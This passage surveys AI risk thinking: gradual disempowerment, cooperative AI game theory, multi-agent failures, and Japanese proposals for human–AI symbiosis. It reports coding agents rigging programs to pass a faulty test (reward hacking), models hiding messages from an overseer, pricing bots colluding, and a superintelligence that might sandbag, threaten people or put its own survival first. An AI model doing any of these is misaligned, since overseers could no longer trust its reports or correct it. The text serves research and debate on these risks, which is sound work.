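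Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would ruin it within months. If that share fell to 3% because AI companies paid nearly all the tax, the government could ignore a strike. People could still vote, but they would have lost their main means of forcing the government to respect their votes.

Kulveit and colleagues trace similar changes in the economy and in culture, where AI comes to produce much of what people read and watch. Changes in one area make the others worse. For example, companies that no longer need workers can lobby a government that no longer needs taxpayers. Critch's production web begins with competition between firms, but in this account people could lose their influence over a government even if it had no rival. Kulveit and colleagues suggested some ways to slow the process, but they thought that nobody had a convincing plan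 to stop it and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the disempowerment is gradual only compared with the usual stories of sudden takeover.

One reader of the paper objected that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, sometimes with good results. European aristocrats lost much of their influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. Hanson's comparison of AI systems to descendants supports the same objection. But the aristocrats needed the same air and food as the people who replaced them, so no factory owner could profit from a country where humans could not live.

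In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises scenarios of gradual catastrophe for leaving out organised resistance. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that every feedback loop in both makes the danger worse. In these accounts, society moves towards catastrophe while people neither reflect on what is happening to them nor organise against it. He considers this implausible, since people have repeatedly influenced which technologies their societies adopted and how they used them.

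This criticism is less damaging to Critch's stories, because people in them do resist. In the version with automated banks, people ask their governments to shut the production web down. They fail because they start too late, when governments could shut it down only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

Jedlička has a reason to expect them to start earlier. People respond to what they think will happen, just as customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and may cause the failure. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs could organise while employers still need them and a strike would hurt. He calls an abrupt social change of this kind a "social singularity", because the mere expectation of very advanced AI could bring it about. Such a movement could slow all the competing firms at once, which no single board can do. But expectation could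 also speed up AI development, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to hurry.

Krueger told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. Writing for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a co-author of the disempowerment paper called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

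### Critch's position in 2025 and 2026

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides the ways AI could lead to the killing of almost everyone into five classes, according to who intends the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI system. Critch wrote it with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman because many people who hear warnings of extinction ask how it could possibly happen.

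Their story of unintended extinction resembles the production web, except that the machines acquire rights. Robots become common around 2027 and make excellent friends because they listen patiently and keep secrets. People begin to argue that society treats robots as slaves, and many robots argue the same because their makers trained them to. More and more countries give them legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and in some countries they hold elected office.

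Humans soon become a minority of both consumers and voters. Solar panels earn more than crops, so they spread across the farmland. People protest, but they lack the money and votes to stop it, and the moral argument for preserving them carries little political weight. Most humans starve within a few years.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, humans lose power by entirely legal means. This casts doubt on the hope that recognising AI systems as persons will by itself lead to peaceful coexistence, though Critch and Tsimerman do not conclude that AI systems should have no rights. Drexler had made strong human security services a condition of such coexistence, whereas Yamakawa came to support it without assuming that people would stay in control.

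The taxonomy also covers wars. In its example of war between states, robots and cheap solar power make countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose by fighting. Leaders who want to look tough program fixed limits into their drone fleets, and one automatic reprisal sets off another. In another example, robotics companies fight their own governments, and a desperate company releases a lethal pathogen. These examples include Jedlička's missing conflict, which kills people sooner than the machine economy would have.

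Critch and Tsimerman deliberately left out solutions because they did not want to settle who should have the power to prevent such disasters. Somebody must have that power, whether it is concentrated or widely shared. They thought most solutions would involve balancing security and liberty, for AI systems as well as for people.

In February 2026 Critch suggested a possible basis for agreement between the two. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without communicating. For example, two friends who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each goes there because the other is most likely to go there, and they can be more confident if both know that the phones are down for everyone.

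Critch applies the idea of a Schelling point to moral judgements. He asks how members of many different civilisations would answer a question such as "Is lying good or bad?" if they could not communicate and were all trying to give the most common answer. He calls something "Schelling-good" if they would call it good under those conditions, but he distinguishes this from actually being good. He expects agreement on some simple questions, because every successful civilisation has had to survive and grow.

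When individuals lean slightly one way, the majority answer of a large group can be much easier to predict than one member's answer. Suppose 60% of a population would call lying bad if each member answered alone. A majority of 11 randomly chosen members would call it bad about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If the members are trying to match each other, the agreement becomes stronger still, because anyone who notices the tendency has a reason to follow it.

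Critch thinks people and AI systems could both use such reasoning to settle on shared norms. AI agents representing different users could agree on rules without revealing the users' private information, and spacecraft too far apart to communicate quickly could coordinate the same way. This picture of a society of AI systems is more hopeful than the production web, and it does not rely on a central authority.

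Even if every board in the production web agreed that driving humanity to extinction is bad, each could still skip the next meeting with its automated executive because its competitors had skipped theirs. To act on this agreement, the boards would need a way to check on each other and a reason to keep their commitments.

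## The cooperative AI research programme, 2020 to the present

The main subjects of cooperative AI include ways to check on others and reasons to keep commitments. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) defined the field as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Allan Dafoe worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had published Drexler's report on AI services the year before. Most of his co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. Dafoe and his co-authors thanked Critch for his input.

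They thought AI researchers had spent too much effort on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. These games suit computers because the best strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, but the players have no reason to cooperate. Such games are also unusual. There are 144 different games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four possible outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Yet about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations of work on several agents were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

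In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case for cooperative AI to a wider audience in *Nature*. In the opening, which appears in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, they blamed the state of the field on "methodological individualism", the habit of studying one agent at a time. They wrote that self-driving cars were learning to handle the natural world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. According to a University of Waterloo summary, they called for more research on cooperative games, social norms and tools that help people cooperate.

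### Cooperation alongside control

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish vertical problems, in which one party has authority over the other, from horizontal problems, in which neither does. A self-driving car that ignores its passenger's request to stop poses a vertical problem. Two cars that meet on a narrow bridge, each obeying a passenger in a hurry, have a horizontal one. Alignment research mostly deals with vertical problems and cooperative AI with horizontal ones.

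Dafoe and colleagues described cooperative AI and alignment as complementary fields. They took each agent's goals as given and left alignment researchers to make an AI system's goals match its owner's intentions. Their programme therefore adds to control-centred alignment rather than rejecting it. For example, self-driving cars that meet on a narrow bridge can work out which of them should reverse and still stop whenever a passenger tells them to.

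The two aims conflict at one point. A promise is worth more if nobody can cancel it, but people who can always correct an AI system can also cancel its promises. If a passenger can override the car's promise to give way, the other car can't rely on it as much. To get the full benefit of cooperation, people would sometimes have to bind themselves as well as their machines, for instance by signing a contract.

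### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

The programme concentrates on four capacities. One is understanding others, which lets an agent predict what they will do from what they know and want. A self-driving car, for example, has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Misunderstanding can cause problems even if nobody disagrees. Suppose two researchers want to work together, and one would accept either of two topics while the other strongly prefers the first. If the flexible one does not know about this preference, she may pick the second topic, and they end up working apart.

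When more than one arrangement is stable, knowing what everyone wants is not enough to coordinate, but communication can help. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, yet each will settle for a hare if he fears that the other will. A hunter who says he will hunt the stag has no reason to lie, so saying it is enough to coordinate them. Similarly, a car that detects debris can warn the cars behind it if their makers have agreed on a signal. Communication helps less when interests conflict. If two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, a driver who is told that the other won't turn may pretend not to have heard.

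Commitment matters when people would gain by breaking their word. A driver who is blocking the road while she waits for a parking space would let the cars behind her pass if she could be sure that none of them would take the space, but she has no reason to believe a stranger's promise. A commitment attaches a penalty to breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible. The most useful kind is often conditional. Some American states have agreed to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states agree to do the same, so no state risks changing its system alone.

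Institutions are the formal or informal rules and norms that shape people's incentives. A city could use AI to set a congestion charge, or a navigation app could spread cars across several routes so that drivers arrive sooner on average. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, which change the game, is harder and more important than playing the existing game well.

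### When a threat sustains cooperation

Repeating a game can change it without any central authority. The boards in Critch's production web failed to keep human approval of their firms' important decisions. Suppose two firms decide every quarter whether to keep it. Their payoffs are as follows, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
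| A drops approval | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single quarter, each firm does better by dropping approval, whatever the other does, although both firms do better if both keep it (3 each) than if both drop it (1 each). Game theorists write *T* for the temptation to defect alone (5), *R* for the reward for mutual cooperation (3) and *P* for the punishment when both defect (1).

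Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, and each firm threatens to drop approval for good if the other ever does. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff next quarter relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if the firms are impatient or think the game may soon end. A firm that always cooperates gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A firm that defects gets the temptation once and the punishment ever after:

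T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At *δ* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, but at *δ* = 0.3 defecting is worth more, 5.4 compared with about 4.3. The threat is credible because once both firms have dropped approval, neither gains by restoring it alone. For the same reason, two firms that start without approval may continue without it, however patient they are.

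The threshold of 0.5 assumes that each firm notices a breach at once. If a breach stays hidden for *k* quarters, the condition becomes *δᵏ* ≥ 0.5. If it takes a year to discover, *δ* must be at least 0.84. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement sustainable even if the firms become no more patient. Retaliation must also do enough harm to deter a breach, which it might not if people were threatening a far stronger AI system. If *P* were 2.9, the threshold would be about 0.95.

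Permanent retaliation also means that a single accidental breach ends cooperation for good. If each firm has a 1% chance of breaching the agreement by accident in any quarter, the chance that the agreement survives falls to one half after about nine years. A firm that plays tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move, so it forgives a rival that returns to cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues add that other players can easily understand this strategy. If the firms know when the agreement will end, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last quarter, so neither can be punished then for defecting in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

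### What the foundation pays for

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 for 2021–2025 to set up a laboratory, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, on the theory of cooperation between machines. The foundation also runs a summer school and supports doctoral students. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but does not cover tuition or living costs.

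The foundation's largest recent funding offer is for work on the risks from large populations of interacting AI agents built and released by many actors. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the foundation invited researchers to apply in 2026 for grants of up to $1 million each.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with partly different aims reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without making any worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

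To demonstrate miscoordination between simulated drivers, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, which have drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them move left. Another model described the road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The failures follow almost directly from teaching the drivers opposite rules, so the figure doesn't indicate how often real cars would fail. But each driver had learned its own country's rule correctly, so both might have passed if tested separately.

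As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which groups of language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. The best models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs. Much more capable models now exist, but greater ability alone may not help, because an agent that is better at fishing can also empty the lake faster.

Copies of one AI model may be able to avoid such conflicts in an unusual way. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent facing its own copy might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. If the chance of a match is *p*, and a lone cooperator gets nothing, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p* and defecting has one of *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%, even if the two will never meet again. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning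 is rational, because the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will do but does not cause it.

Collusion already occurs with much simpler software. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted programs that set prices using data on competitors and other information. Where only two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. Researchers who studied this market concluded that the programs had adapted to keep prices high, which could happen without anyone telling them to collude.

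Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A buyer refuses a good used car because the seller cannot prove it is good |
| Network effects | Small changes spread or accumulate through connections | A news story loses facts each time a model rewrites it |
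| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour harmful traits | Developers keep the agents that win by deceiving rivals |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops | Two pricing bots on Amazon drive a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw | An automatic system retaliates after a false alarm |
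| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Models that are harmless separately complete a cyberattack in small steps |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the links between agents | One doctored image spreads hidden instructions through a million agents |

They tested the second factor on 100 news articles. One model wrote ten factual questions about each article. Another repeatedly rewrote the article in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour, and then tried to answer the questions from the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% after eight rewrites, a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, which an editor checking each version against the last could easily miss. Some of the lost answers may be details that a light-hearted version left out, so the result is better evidence that information disappears than that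 falsehoods replace it.

Most of these failures can happen while every agent does what its owner wants. Hammond and colleagues conclude that alignment is not enough, since even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce a disaster. Their remedies mostly extend human control to groups of agents. They want developers to test agents together, give them verifiable identities and make their actions reversible.

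### How cheating spread among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) is the largest study of this question. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring method. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each of which is one session of a language model. Vaid registered the designs and predictions in advance.

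Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting a correct program that failed it, or cheat by making the program return the wrong answer.

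In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. The record usually marked each program as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not. The results below come from several experiments on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
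| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| Unmarked cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because those records came from live teams. A problem that led one member to cheat would probably lead the others to cheat too. Vaid addressed this in a later experiment by writing the records himself. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Cheating also rose in two other OpenAI models, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

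Agents cheated partly because they assumed that anything that would be accepted was allowed. The first-round cheating in teams came largely from one sentence in the instructions, under which a program counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The record also kept rejected work visible, which showed agents how to cheat and would explain why many copied a cheat that a reviewer had just rejected.

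The habit of cheating persisted within a conversation but largely did not pass to a new agent. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see six neighbours' work and nobody marked anything as accepted. He planted one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

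The planted cheater cannot explain most of the early cases, because about 21 of the 191 other agents in a network (11%) cheated early and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Some agents may instead have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. The spread of cheating also depends heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the network experiment.

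How an agent responds to a cheat also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so his result does not establish a general ranking. Nearly all of his own experiments used a single model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

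The results matter for any plan that relies on AI systems to keep one another honest. In 2019 Yamakawa assumed that designers could build good faith into each agent of his peacekeeping system. Vaid's agents followed or broke the rules depending on the other agents around them, though the model itself stayed the same, so testing one agent alone would not show how far to trust a group. Given this, Drexler's advice to limit contact between AI systems looks sensible.

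Honest agents still had considerable influence if they spoke before the system had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in an unmarked record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A warning written into the record above an agent's own code had almost no effect, so the design of the channel matters as well as the agents' honesty. Mutual monitoring can work, but a single poorly designed automatic check can undo most of its effect.

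### The programme's own doubts

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that most skills that help agents cooperate also have harmful uses. An agent that understands what others want can find their weaknesses. Learning to recognise lies also helps an agent tell better ones. An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. If one of the two drivers racing towards each other visibly locks the steering wheel, the other has to swerve, and if both do it, they crash. Researchers cannot simply remove the capacity to coerce, because the threat of punishment keeps the firms honest in the repeated game above.

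Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless proposed that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They argued that gains in coercive skill partly cancel out, as when two evenly matched chess players both take lessons and remain evenly matched, while gains from cooperation add up. They also pointed to the long trend in nature and history towards larger cooperative groups, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states.

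The first argument requires the gains to be fairly equal. If a company's AI negotiator is far better than anything its customers have, the gains do not cancel out. The second argument is less reassuring for outsiders, since many states grew by conquering their neighbours, and Dafoe and colleagues thought that competition between groups had probably driven the whole trend. They suggested favouring tools that are hard to use for coercion, such as contracts, which take effect only if every party consents. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since paid Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop ways of measuring how good AI systems are at coercion.

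The programme's work on collusion could do the most damage to control-centred alignment. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, so, like Drexler's critics and monitors, they are vulnerable if the systems collude. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model in 26% of attempts, despite an equally capable overseer. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 18%. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the experiment tested their ability to do so, not their inclination. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether safeguards like Drexler's work.

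Cooperation among AI systems may also leave people out even if no one plots against them. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum whose owners added AI bots to enliven the discussion, but the bots ended up talking mostly to each other. The same could happen in an economy. Suppose two AI systems and a group of people can produce 12 units together, and the AI systems can produce 10 without the people. An equal three-way split gives each party 4, but the two AI systems get 5 each if they work only with each other. Better communication and firmer commitments between the AI systems would make it easier for them to leave people out.

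Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, but the theory does not specify who should take part. Dafoe and colleagues relied on alignment to give AI systems aims that serve people. If alignment failed, AI systems that cooperated well with each other could be more dangerous to people than systems that remained in conflict.

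## Japanese symbiosis proposals after the assumption of control was dropped, 2023–2026

In about 2023, Yamakawa stopped assuming that people could control the strongest AI systems. In his first response, *Life revolution scenario* (Yamakawa and Matsuo, 2023), he and Yutaka Matsuo proposed that humanity hand control of technology to a society of "digital life forms", autonomous AI agents that would eventually maintain and reproduce themselves. Matsuo is an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, where Yamakawa also works.

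### Handing over to digital life

Yamakawa and Matsuo called whoever can use technology to dominate other life forms the "technological ruler". They thought humans, who hold that position now, were poorly suited to keep it. A ruler that is no longer the most intelligent will struggle to stay in charge, and people cannot improve their brains quickly because children's brains resemble their parents'. Living things also multiply exponentially, each looking after itself, until they run short of resources and fight over what is left. A fight with modern weapons could destroy the whole biosphere.

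They argued that digital life could escape these limits for much the same reasons Yamakawa gave in 2019 for expecting machines to keep the peace. Agents can also share designs across the whole society and lie dormant when they are not needed.

But agents that can lie dormant may not choose to. Hanson also assumed that minds can be copied, and he concluded that the copies would multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of existing. Suppose a million agents copy themselves only when their society needs more of them, but one agent starts doubling its copies every week. After 20 weeks, its copies outnumber all the other agents. The society stays frugal only if it can stop that agent in time.

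Yamakawa and Matsuo wanted the rulers to share one ultimate goal so that they would not go to war. The only goal the two thought all life might share was the "survival of information". They admitted that this did not strictly follow from their account of life, but they saw no better candidate. They urged people to stop putting their own species first, and wrote that the goal would be met if information about humans survived as part of what digital life preserved. An archive of human genomes, books and films could meet that standard even if humans were extinct.

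Yamakawa later withdrew the paper from the journal and reworked its first half as *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024), with more emphasis on human survival. The new title no longer mentions ceding power, and he now described digital life as a possible source of support for human society. He expected superintelligence within about ten years, but thought digital life might need several decades to a few hundred years to sustain itself in the physical world. He argued that people could not understand a digital life society well enough to manage it, so it would have to keep itself stable before it could support others.

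This argument establishes at most that digital life forms could live peacefully with one another. Most of Yamakawa's work since 2024 has been about the separate question of whether they would also support people.

### Five futures

In 2024 Yamakawa drew a flowchart of how superintelligence might lead to five kinds of world. Some branches depend on whether people can build superintelligence, whether they can stop the race to build it and whether they can control it. Others depend on the superintelligence's own ethics.

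| World | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| The present order continues | They avoid every disaster and stay in charge |
| Disaster | War, disease, environmental collapse or a hostile or indifferent superintelligence destroys them |
| A guardian | A superintelligence manages the world and protects human and other life |
| A successor | A superintelligence guides them gently to extinction to reduce suffering, and carries on without them |
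| An end to all life | They die out in the same gentle way, and the superintelligence ends too |

Yamakawa considered only the first and third of these relatively desirable. The last two can happen even if the superintelligence is benevolent, because all life involves suffering and having less life is one way to reduce it. People therefore need a superintelligence that cares about them and thinks their lives are worth continuing.

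He treated control as a question of how long it would last. If people could control a superintelligence for twenty years, they would have that time to deal with other dangers. AI systems might also need people for decades to run chip factories and obtain materials, which would give both sides a reason to cooperate. But an AI system might instead offer one country exclusive benefits in return for help, threaten people into helping, or pretend to be less capable than it was until it no longer needed anyone.

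### Post-singularity symbiosis

In June 2024 Yamakawa proposed a field of study for the worlds in which control fails. He called it post-singularity symbiosis, after the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and begin to transform the world. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* breaks down the assumption that people cannot control superintelligence as they wish into three premises:

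- **Superintelligence arrival realism.** A superintelligence beyond human control will probably arrive, because the technology is advancing and people will find it hard to stop.
- **Superintelligence-centred long-termism.** Any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its software and the hardware it runs on.
- **Conditional preservation of human values.** People should accept this situation and look for ways to survive and develop that keep as many of their present values as possible.

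The third premise is really an aim. It implies that people may have to give up some of their values in order to survive.

Yamakawa argues against control because he expects that people will not be able to check the work of systems far more capable than they are, that values fixed in advance will go out of date, and that groups of AI systems will behave in ways nobody designed. He also expects an AI system's concern for its own survival to displace the goals people gave it.

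Superintelligence analysis, one of the proposed field's three areas, would study how a superintelligence, or a society of them, might think and behave. Researchers could simulate many interacting agents to see what values develop and what makes their society unstable. They would also try to estimate how useful people are to AI systems, and when people might stop being useful. Yamakawa's example is AlphaGo, which first learned the board game Go from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them and beat it easily.

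The second area, superintelligence guidance, covers ways of influencing a superintelligence for the better. People might encourage it to be altruistic, help it through an unstable early period or build AI systems that act as interpreters. In another 2024 paper, Yamakawa suggested that AI modelled on the human brain could serve as an interpreter, since it might think in a human way at close to the speed of a superintelligence.

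Guidance also includes threats. People could prepare to disable electronics worldwide with an electromagnetic pulse, or pretend to have kill switches that do not exist. Yamakawa presented these threats as ways to make a superintelligence more robust against attack, but warned that they might destroy its trust in people. The bluff might also fail because he described it on a public website, and future AI systems may well learn about it from their training data.

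The third area, human enhancement, concerns how people would adapt. They would need new sources of purpose if work disappeared, new social and political systems, and perhaps settlements in space. Yamakawa drafted ten principles for human survival, including passing on human culture and decentralising society so that no single AI system can dominate it. Four of the ten explicitly assume that AI is in control.

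Later that year, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) added the well-being of AI systems to the field's aims. In a later comment, Yoshinori Okamoto announced a first workshop for 3 March 2025, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Pennsylvania, and called legal rights for AI an important element of symbiosis.

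### The hope for a benevolent superintelligence

None of this helps people much if a superintelligence is indifferent to them. Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, examined whether it might come to care about every sentient being, including those of no use to it. He considered whether superintelligent systems might need such an attitude to survive in a society of their own, or might arrive at it by exploring values for themselves. He concluded that universal altruism was realistic and promising.

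The need to survive in a society gives its members a reason to look after each other, but much less reason to look after outsiders who can neither help nor harm them. Yudkowsky raised the same objection to Hanson's argument about law.

Yamakawa turned to the philosopher Alan Gewirth for an argument that would cover outsiders. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that action requires, and so must claim a right to them. Since the only basis for this claim is being an agent with purposes, anyone who makes it must grant the same right to every other such agent or contradict themselves. The result is close to the rule that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us.

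The argument is doubtful where it moves from valuing freedom to claiming a right to it. Bostrom's sand-counting AI needs to keep running in order to count, and it could understand that people need their freedom just as much. It could still lock them up without contradicting itself, provided it never held that anyone *ought* to respect anyone's needs. One would expect this from the orthogonality thesis.

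The thesis doesn't rule out a benevolent superintelligence, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Developers also don't choose goals at random, and an AI system that learned from human writing might start much closer to human concerns than a machine built to count sand. If superintelligence turns out benevolent, the reason will be not only its intelligence but also its training and circumstances, which people can influence.

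Yamakawa has also compared the future position of people to the present position of animals. He thought that if a superintelligence developed something like the ethics people apply to animals, it would probably protect people's welfare and dignity, as long as they did not behave like pests. This precedent is not very comforting, because people slaughter tens of billions of animals a year for food even though many believe that animal suffering matters.

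In 2025 Yamakawa named this hope the "benevolent convergence hypothesis", which holds that advanced AI may, under certain conditions, converge on benevolent values. He adopted it partly because human efforts would be futile if such convergence were impossible.

This is a reason to act as if the hypothesis might be true and provides no evidence that it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that benevolent convergence is possible at all, and that preparation would then raise the chance of achieving it from 20% to 50%. Preparation improves humanity's overall prospects by

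0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. That would be well worth having. But if the same effort spent on control would add five points, people should spend it on control. Yamakawa himself allows that they might find a way to control superintelligence or decide not to build it, so effort would not be futile even if the hypothesis were false.

His practical plan is therefore broader than the hypothesis. It combines AI systems that develop cooperative ethics for themselves with conventional alignment and several layers of monitoring. It also calls for diplomacy to keep human society stable and an international alliance to liaise with AI. He no longer assumes that control will succeed, but he still recommends attempting it.

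### The manifesto and its programme

Yamakawa released *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* in his own name on 13 June 2025, at the Interop Tokyo technology conference. Its signatories declare that the best hope for a lasting future is a world in which "diverse intelligences—including humans and AIs—live in symbiosis and flourish together". They also declare their belief that these intelligences should protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks.

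Nine people had signed before the launch. Besides Yampolskiy, they included the neural network theorist Shunichi Amari, the American computer scientist Mark S. Miller, the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi, a manga artist and a science fiction writer. About a month after the launch, Yamakawa (2025), in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, counted more than 170 signatures and hoped for thousands.

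Yamakawa held the dialogue on 15 July for people who were interested but had not signed. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, the speakers suggested several reasons why people hesitated to sign. Employees of AI companies cannot easily endorse symbiosis while their employers describe AI as a tool. Others may instinctively fear more intelligent beings, or hold a religious view that puts humans above everything else. The most substantial reason was that symbiosis seems unrealistic to people who expect AI to quickly surpass humanity by a wide margin. Better publicity won't persuade them, because they disagree with Yamakawa about what is likely to happen.

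Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher and one of the first nine signatories, answered people who regard AI as merely a tool by saying that a tool can also be a partner. He gave the example of shogi, or Japanese chess. When programs began to challenge human players, some of the developers received threats. Now the programs are far stronger than any human, the champion Sota Fujii trains with them, and the game attracts more attention than before. The example gives reason to hope that human pride can survive stronger AI, but a shogi program doesn't compete with players for anything they need, and it stops when someone closes it.

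At the same event Yamakawa presented a programme with four parts. Emergent machine ethics would guide AI systems towards norms favourable to humanity. In an AI immune system, AI systems would watch for others that turn harmful and restrain them. A mutual benefit treaty would commit people and AI systems to defend each other and provide the international framework for running the other parts. Decentralised human organisations that AI systems trust would help lead a transition from human government to joint government and then to government by AI.

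Yamakawa argued that people would be safer at the end of this transition than on their own, because friendly AI systems could take charge of technologies such as nuclear weapons. The argument addresses his old fear of too many people with the power to destroy humanity. How good it is depends largely on how dangerous the world would be without AI in charge. Suppose humanity runs a 1% risk of extinction every year, and a friendly guardian would reduce this to 0.1%. The chance of surviving a century rises from

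0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

The handover would improve people's odds of survival as long as its own chance of killing everyone was below about 60%. If the yearly risk were only 0.1% to begin with, and the guardian would reduce it to 0.01%, that threshold would fall to about 9%. Both calculations count only survival, not the loss of self-government.

When an audience member asked what humans could offer AI, Yamakawa pointed to the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over a very long time, which AI systems could use as a model. AI systems could presumably study this without keeping the treaty. People would have a stronger position while AI systems still needed them for chips and materials, so the early years would be the time to negotiate. Once that need had passed, the treaty would depend on the AI systems' own values or their wish to keep each other's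 trust.

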